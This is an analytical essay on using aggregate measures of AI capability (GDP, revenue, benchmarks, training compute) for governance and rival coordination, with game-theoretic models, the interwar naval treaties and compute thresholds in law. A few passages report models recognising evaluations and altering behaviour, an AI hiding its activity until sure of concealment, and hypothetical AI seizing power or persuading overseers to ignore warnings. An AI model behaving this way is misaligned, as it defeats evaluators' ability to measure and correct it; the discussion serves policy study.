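# Measuring aggregate AI capability as a basis for governance and coordination during a gradual takeoff

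## Why a gradual takeoff gives measurement a role in governance

An aggregate measure of AI is a single number that summarises the state of the technology across many tasks or systems, much as gross domestic product (GDP) summarises a country's economy. Governments, AI developers and research groups now want such a measure to help them judge when to test more strictly, when to slow down, and whether a rival is keeping to the same pace. In 2026, employees of the leading laboratories called for tools of this sort. Whether a measure can serve these purposes depends on how good it is and on how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelming, because a warning helps only if there is time to act on it.

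Measures of AI progress track three different things: capability, which is what the best systems can do; capacity, which is how much computing power exists to build and run them; and pace, which is how fast either is changing. Capability and capacity can change separately. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of that year, and that gains of this kind had come largely without larger training runs. Anyone who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed these gains. A new data centre adds to capacity when it opens, but it adds to capability only after someone trains a better model in it.

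Computing work has a natural unit, the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used across two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns it into a useful system, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An aggregate measure of capability usually combines many benchmark results into one score.

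### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length. According to a note by Daniel Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories leave it vague when a takeoff starts and ends.

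In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that is easier to check, based on world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

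An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as the world economy grows now. "Gradual", as opposed to "sudden", therefore describes such a takeoff better than "slow" does. But a gradual takeoff could still be dangerous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but dangerously steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicts significantly superhuman systems within another year.

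Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before the good version. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly less intelligent one that would already transform the economy. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the sudden view, agreed that precursors always exist but denied that they have proportionate effects. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the planet. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval and manufacture take much longer. Yudkowsky therefore expects world GDP to stay on its usual trend until the world ends abruptly.

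Historical evidence gives limited support to Christiano's view. Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output to see whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since, even during the Industrial Revolution. But the older case coincides with the beginning of agriculture, which is the kind of transition people have in mind when they discuss takeoff, and the records for that period are very thin.

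The disagreement decides whether measurement has any job to do. Suppose a number crosses its warning level on a certain date. Somebody then needs time to collect and publish the figure, and somebody else needs time to decide on a response and carry it out. The measure is useful only if

date of warning + time to publish + time to act < date of the event.

In a takeoff of days, no institution can satisfy this inequality, however good the measure, so any precautions have to be in place beforehand. In a takeoff of three years, a monthly figure allows several rounds of decisions, and an annual one allows two or three readings. These delays already matter. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment for policymakers chaired by Bengio, first appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio and colleagues were issuing an interim update because a yearly report could not keep up with the field.

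### Economic output as a gauge

Christiano's definition suggests GDP as an aggregate measure. Statistical offices already collect it, and it covers everything that people pay for. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. What matters for anyone hoping to reduce the risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce it. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of advances in AI, but they may depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together therefore has to argue for it.

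He listed many ways in which the point of no return could come before the world economy speeds up. Speeding up the economy means automating many jobs, which requires AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. But becoming the power behind a political faction might take only one very capable system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. New products need factories and have to displace established firms, which can take years, while wars are sometimes quicker. Governments might hoard the best systems instead of selling them. Or an AI with bad aims might only need to persuade the people in charge to keep ignoring the few who worry about it.

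Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonial conquest. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and did not pick up much until around 1850. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic translated the period to modern speeds, with US output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in 7. In that version the warning is hard to miss. The reply was that 1700 marks when things first seemed to accelerate sharply, and that the point of no return had already passed. Kokotajlo advises against relying heavily on the analogy, which seems right.

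One of his invented cases is a stronger objection to the GDP definition than the history is. A government pools the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return passes. But it is far too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Under Christiano's definition, this is a slow takeoff, even though the chance to act disappeared before growth changed.

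The best reply is that the abilities needed for research are hard to separate from those needed for other work. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that most of a researcher's tasks require not only reasoning but also acting independently, working with more than text, and staying coherent over long stretches of work. AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total than research. The effect on growth might be very large. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether substantial automation could speed up world growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano also remained unpersuaded, by Kokotajlo's account. He expects AI products to be developed so quickly that they will raise output in the months or years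 before much better systems exist.

This reply makes a better case for the size of the effect than for its timing. It establishes that AI able to replace researchers could transform the economy, but GDP records only what firms have put to use. A laboratory can set a new model to work on its own research within days, while a hospital needs longer to adopt one. Matthew Barnett raised a further difficulty in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay. Citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, he said that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required such costly reorganisation that they may have reduced output at first.

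Even if the reply is entirely right, GDP gives little advance warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI perfectly substitutes for human labour, total output is human output plus AI output, human output stays constant, and AI output triples every year. The yearly growth rates follow from these assumptions by arithmetic.

| Year | AI output relative to human output | Growth of total output |
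|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% to 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 11% to 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% to 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% to 300% | 100% |

Over years 1 to 4 the economy almost exactly doubles, and a little ordinary human growth completes the doubling, so this is a gradual takeoff by Christiano's definition. A recession could hide the first year's contribution, but the second year's is hard to miss, and that year ends two years before the doubling year begins. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the sequence would be 1%, 11%, 100%, and a statistician would see only one unusual year before the economy doubled.

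The world economy is still well short of any of this. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, with the AI boom offsetting part of the damage from expensive oil and gas. Much of what AI now adds to growth is spending on chips, data centres and power stations. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* reports that this spending is running ahead of any widespread improvement in productivity. Official US figures also understate GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, Epoch AI estimated in August 2026, because they miss value from firms, chiefly Nvidia, that design chips and leave the manufacturing to others.

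Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* assesses twelve indicators every month and currently finds no decisive evidence of takeoff. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, so its tracker is useful for confirming that a takeoff has begun but poorly suited to anticipating one.

Company revenue reacts faster than GDP. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since customers don't pay without getting something in return. He put the combined revenue growth of the frontier companies (those with the most capable models, here excluding Google's Gemini) at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. He notes that part of that rise reflects Anthropic's growing share of the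 total, as it was expanding faster than OpenAI, and that the rate might fall once Anthropic could no longer take market share. Revenue also has a more serious fault, which it shares with GDP. It misses even very capable models if a laboratory keeps them for its own research, because they bring in no sales.

Adoption figures are even less informative. Bengio and colleagues noted that by autumn 2025, more than half of professional developers on the programming site Stack Overflow reported using AI tools regularly. That share would barely change if the tools became ten times more capable.

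### What a measure could be for

People who ask for an aggregate measure often have different purposes in mind, and a number that serves one may be useless for another.

The least demanding purpose of a capability measure is shared awareness, where governments, developers and the public base their arguments on the same figure. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, serves a similar purpose in prose. The figure can be approximate because no obligations depend on its exact value.

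A trigger is a value at which a duty begins, such as testing a model or reporting it to a regulator. Rules on training compute already work this way. The safeguards that developers adopted in 2025 show what can follow when a model reaches a trigger. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections because the models' knowledge of biological and other weapons had become a concern, although the companies could neither prove the danger nor rule it out. The companies were responding to a specific ability, whereas an aggregate trigger is cruder and can only identify models that should be examined for such abilities. That is tolerable because a trigger set too low leads to some unnecessary testing.

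A limit is a level of measured capability that developers agree not to exceed until some condition is met, such as better safeguards. Setting it too low holds back useful and harmless systems, while setting it too high permits what it was meant to prevent. A limit also gives every party a reason to make its own systems appear less capable.

The remaining use of measurement is to check that others comply with an agreement, and the quantity measured need not be the one the agreement limits. Two rivals could agree to limit capability, which is hard to observe from outside, and look for violations by counting chips, which are easier to observe because they occupy buildings and draw power. For this purpose, a rough figure that an outsider can obtain independently is better than a precise one supplied by the party being checked.

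### Five tests for a measure

A measure used in governance must first be valid, meaning that it tracks whatever the decision is about. A benchmark can fail this requirement even if nobody cheats. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real computer-based projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video game development. In autumn 2025 the best AI agent could fully automate 2.5% of these projects, although AI systems already scored highly on many narrower tests. That figure is now out of date, but the gap shows that a high score can be a poor guide to economic usefulness.

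A measure must also be available before the danger arises. Developers can estimate training compute before a training run starts, whereas benchmark scores require a trained model, revenue requires customers, and GDP reflects the technology only after the economy has reorganised around it. But earlier measures tend to be less valid, since developers can learn much less about what a model will do from its planned training compute than from the model itself.

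Measurements are comparable between developers when equal values indicate roughly equal capability. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark and get scores that aren't comparable because one allowed its model more attempts or better software tools. A footnote explaining the difference may be enough when the scores are used for shared awareness, but a common limit requires common test conditions.

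Outsiders' ability to verify a measurement matters most when the developer has an interest in the result. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers put the productivity gain from the company's Mythos model at about four times, while Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research estimated 1.6 times. Neither figure came from an audit, so a regulator who had to act on one of them would have little basis for choosing between them.

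Resistance to gaming is the hardest test for a measure to pass. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded or penalised by it. If a city fines its bus company for late arrivals, for example, drivers who are running late may skip stops, which improves the punctuality figures but leaves passengers behind. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real use.

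An AI system can also distort the results of its own tests. Laboratory studies show that some models can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Yudkowsky expects the problem to worsen abruptly, because an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it was confident of hiding everything.

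## Does knowing a rival's strength make cooperation easier?

Even a measure that passed all five tests might not help rivals hold back, because they might race harder once they saw where the others stood. The theory of repeated games gives reasons to expect that better information supports cooperation, but models of technology races, in which developers trade safety for speed, give reasons to expect the opposite under some conditions. There is also a historical case from 1922 to 1936, when the main naval powers limited their fleets by tonnage.

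### Restraint as a repeated game

In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a laboratory or country that slows down alone risks defeat. In such a dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Both defect if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, cheating can lose them cooperation later, though only if somebody notices it.

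Suppose two laboratories agree to hold back. Each month of mutual restraint is worth c to each of them. A laboratory that secretly breaks the agreement earns d a month, which is more than c. Once the other laboratory finds out, the agreement collapses and both race, earning p a month, which is less than c. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much a payoff loses by coming a month later. If discovery takes L months, the cheater earns d for L months and p from then on. The two courses are worth, in total,

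restraint: c / (1 − δ)

cheating: [d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L] / (1 − δ)

and restraint is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

If d = 5, c = 3, p = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the agreement holds if a breach is detected within six months but fails if detection takes seven. In total, restraint is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-month delay and 30.9 with a seven-month one. A quarterly figure would be frequent enough for these laboratories, but not an annual one.

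The discount factor δ reflects both the players' impatience and the chance that the game ends. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody wins the race outright, even perfectly patient players should use a monthly δ of 0.9, which makes a payoff a year away worth only 28% of the same payoff now. A faster takeoff raises that chance, which lowers δ and shortens the permissible delay. With the same payoffs, the limit is 13 months at δ = 0.95, three months at 0.8 and one month at 0.5, and below 0.5 a monthly measure is too slow.

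*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves that if all information arrives within a fixed number of periods, players who are patient enough can still reach the outcomes that instant information would have allowed. They can do this by splitting the game into separate threads, so that behaviour in January affects only behaviour in July, by which time everyone has seen it. Each thread is then an ordinary game without delays but with a lower discount factor. However, a race tends to make players less patient, and harsher penalties are an imperfect substitute for faster detection. *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags* (Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita) finds that even optimal punishments fail to restore cooperation between colluding firms as detection lags grow.

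The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. If secret defection is worth 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the permissible delay falls to two months. The formula assumes that a cheater loses its advantage when it is caught. If a few months' head start brings lasting dominance, the cheater keeps earning more than c after discovery, and the threat of collapse no longer deters it.

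*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that its benefits may be overestimated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, d may be no larger than c, in which case restraint is worthwhile no matter how slowly cheating is detected. Measurement would then matter less for catching cheats than for reassuring each side that the other sees its interests the same way.

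### What noise adds

The calculation so far assumes that discovery is certain after a fixed delay. Real measures miss some breaches and report others that never happened. Let q be the probability that a monthly reading exposes a breach that is under way, and let f be the probability that it wrongly reports one when both sides comply. If any reported breach ends the agreement, restraint pays when

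(c − p) / (1 − δ(1 − f)) ≥ (d − p) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

Each side of this inequality is the value of a course of action minus the value of immediate collapse. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, the inequality simplifies to q ≥ 1/9 + 2f.

If there are no false alarms, a measure can support an agreement even with only a one-in-nine chance each month of detecting an ongoing breach. Detection then takes nine months on average, which is longer than the agreement could withstand if the delay were fixed. An uncertain delay deters cheating better because the breach is sometimes discovered early, and early discovery hurts the cheater most.

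False alarms do more damage. If 5% of monthly readings are false alarms, the measure has to catch about 21% of breaches each month, compared with 11% with no false alarms. Even if every party complies, the agreement has only a 54% chance of surviving its first year. Making the alarm more sensitive usually raises both the detection rate q and the false-alarm rate f, and in this example q has to rise two percentage points for each point f rises.

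One remedy for false alarms is to wait for a second reading. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.25%, but waiting gives a cheater at least another month. If both readings share the same flaw, such as a leaked benchmark, the second adds nothing. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes between lower interest rates, which make players more patient, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of accumulated information. These three changes are equivalent under perfect monitoring but have to be analysed separately when monitoring is noisy, so publishing more often doesn't necessarily help.

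### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with no agreement among them. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

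The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, because giving up all safety adds only one point to a team's score.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could choose slightly less than 0.5, win the race, and have almost an even chance of a working AI instead of a payoff of zero. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, where the laggard could catch up only by abandoning safety altogether. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A smaller lead makes disaster more likely, whereas a leader who is ahead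 by a full point can be completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can expect to be ahead, so it takes more care. Only a weak team cuts many corners, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. If the teams also know each other's capability, there is an added danger that two strong teams may discover they are nearly level. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for two teams at maximum enmity.

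| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Complete ignorance is safest throughout, but it is hardly an option for laboratories that test their own models every day. The practical comparison is between the last two columns, where public information is never safer than each team knowing only its own capability. That result depends on the level of enmity, e. If e falls to 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

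The chance of disaster also depends on the number of rivals. At maximum enmity, with μ at 2 and full information, it rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

### How much a small lead is worth

A weak point of this model is that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind often gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but made winning a matter of probability. If one state's score exceeds the other's by k, it wins with probability

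1 / (1 + exp(−mk)).

The parameter m sets how decisive a lead is in the race. A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety increases the chance of victory by more. Decisiveness, m, also determines whether public information makes the race safer. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When luck matters a good deal, nearly level rivals gain little by cutting corners on safety, and a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Without that knowledge, a weak state might gamble in the hope that the race is close.

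The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A credible count might have prevented much of this buildup. But learning a rival's strength can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had not made a priority.

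These episodes make the mechanisms easier to believe, but they do little to test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues have only one historical case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information, and each case has other possible explanations. They use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as an example of secrecy keeping a close race calm, but it may have provoked no race because few of its neighbours could have competed. Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology matures and researchers become more certain of what works. If so, publishing capabilities becomes more dangerous towards the end of a race, when governments most want the information.

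### Which assumptions decide the matter

The race models leave out agreements. A state in them can respond to what it learns only by choosing how much safety to give up, whereas a player in a repeated game can also reward a rival's restraint or stop showing restraint itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements let states make their behaviour depend on each other's. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The case for shared measurement is therefore strongest when the takeoff leaves time for several rounds of response, a small lead is not decisive, and rivals are not bitter enemies.

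The size of the gap matters even when rivals can make agreements. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analysed pacts in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when technological supremacy is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology until it catches up. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind is itself a cause of recklessness, and a public league table would show every laboratory but one that it is behind.

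Repeated cooperation requires knowing whether a rival is keeping its promise, while the race models concern knowing how strong the rival is. An inspector could keep the scores confidential and report only whether each laboratory is below an agreed limit. This would still deter cheating without revealing who is ahead. But a common limit also encourages every laboratory to move up to it. If the agreement then collapsed, all the parties would know that they were nearly level, which is the most dangerous starting point in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

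Monitoring can also reveal more than either side intends. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but inspections that provide it may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. If no level of access can expose cheating without revealing too much, no deal is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one. The paper finds that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, because inspections gave away too much.

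### Limiting navies by tonnage

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. They faced another expensive race to build warships after the First World War, and one of their aims was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament", according to the preamble reproduced in SDSU's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. The treaty set the following totals for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

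| Country | Capital ships, tons | Ratio | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.75 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.75 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and navies could generally replace one only after 20 years.

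Japan had wanted 70% of the American total and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the US negotiators knew how much Japan would concede. Japan still had good reason to accept. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also reduce the American fleet and make it less of a threat in the Pacific. In the repeated game, p was low for Japan because it would probably have lost an unlimited race.

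The parties then had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything on board. The obvious method was to weigh ships with some fraction of their fuel and supplies (Naval Gazing, 2018). The Americans objected that their ships needed much longer range because of the Pacific. If fuel counted, an American ship of a given tonnage would be weaker than an Italian one designed for short trips in the Mediterranean.

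The compromise was "standard displacement". The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines it as the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition and stores, but "without fuel or reserve feed-water on board". This shared definition outlasted most of the limits and proved easier to preserve than agreement on how much tonnage each country should have. The London treaty of 1930 applied it to all surface warships and added a separate rule for submarines (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The 1936 treaty used almost the same wording for surface ships (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

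The totals stopped the battleship race, but competition moved to ships they didn't cover. The 1922 treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns and set no limit on their number. The maximum soon became the normal size for new heavy cruisers, since any navy that built smaller ones expected to be outgunned. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser limits, largely because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer large ones. The 1930 treaty set totals for heavy cruisers of 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. France and Italy did not accept the corresponding limits.

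The definitions also gave designers an incentive to plan ships that fell just outside them. The 1922 treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the Ryūjō, a carrier of about 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty closed this loophole.

Some navies understated the figures. Japan announced its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, although the design was about 1,000 tons heavier. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded 11,000 tons, although the limit was 10,000. One, the Gorizia, entered service at the end of 1931, but British officers found out how heavy it was only in 1936, more than four years later, when an explosion on board forced it into Gibraltar for repairs. The agreement could tolerate this detection lag because a slightly overweight cruiser gave Italy little advantage, so d barely exceeded c.

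Large breaches of the capital-ship limits would have been much harder to hide. Coe and Vaynman attribute the limits' relative success to espionage, which could verify compliance without inspections. Spies could count the battleships in a shipyard even if they couldn't determine each ship's tonnage. Attempts between the wars to limit arms more broadly failed. France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses.

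The system ended because Japan left openly, not because of undetected cheating. Many Japanese officers had always resented the fleet ratio, and their faction gained influence as the country became more militaristic. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the next conference in London. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March, but it limited only the size of ships, not the total size of fleets. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

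This history supports the repeated-game account up to a point. Visible ships and slow construction sustained restraint for over a decade among governments that preferred it to a race. But once a government values restraint no more than open competition, c equals p, the right-hand side of the first inequality becomes 1, and even the fastest measurement cannot sustain the agreement. The history is weaker evidence about the race models, because battleships did not threaten their builders with a shared disaster. Britain and the United States also had equal fleets without much enmity, so their peaceful parity is not strong evidence that equal and hostile AI developers would be safe.

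### Where the parallel with AI fails

A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch, whereas an AI model is a file that its developer can copy or keep secret, and further post-training can make it more capable without visible construction. Counting chips is the nearest equivalent to counting battleships, but it measures capacity better than capability. Finding out what a model can do usually requires access to it, and that access might reveal how its developer built it, which would make the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe severe.

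Tonnage also remained a reasonable guide to a battleship's strength for most of the time the treaty was in force, although aircraft were making battleships less important. Measures of AI capability go out of date much faster, as the size of training runs did in 2025.

A lead in AI may also be worth more than a lead in battleships. One extra battleship did not give a navy permanent control of the oceans. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that some arms agreements rest on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race for a durable monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. Such a race is the high-m case, in which public information is most dangerous and a cheater has least to fear from being caught.

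Battleships had no civilian use, so limiting them took nothing away from civilians and saved a great deal of money. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma states face when a technology has both military and civilian uses and they want to restrain the military uses without losing the civilian ones. A limit on general AI capability would hold back medical research along with cyberattacks, which lowers c for everyone who complies. The naval treaties also bound five governments that controlled their own fleets, whereas many parties to an AI agreement would be private companies, and a joint promise to slow down may raise antitrust problems for them.

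## Training compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have so far put one aggregate measure of AI into law, the training compute of an individual model. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and a regulator can use it as a proxy for capability, which is hard to measure directly. It resembles a battleship's tonnage in both respects, and like tonnage it depends heavily on what the definition includes.

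### The thresholds and what they set off

The United States set the earliest threshold, 10^26 training operations, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), developers had to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models above the threshold, report how they protected the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

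The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers that hold it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to reserve formal powers for cases where those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

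The Act allows for the European presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out the argument that safeguards have already made the model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

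California first tried a broader law, Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the version that passed the legislature also required the computing to have cost more than $100 million, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California's later law, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

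| Law | Threshold | What it sets off | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
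| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives 10^26 as the current threshold in both states. According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Congress has several proposals before it but has enacted none.

A revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier rules, even when cheaper chips let them train large models. It also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, because revenue does not reflect capabilities that a developer has not sold. Such a laboratory could train a model above 10^26 FLOP with investors' money and avoid the duties that California reserves for large developers.

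### How a developer arrives at the number

For most language models the estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two operations, multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

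Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

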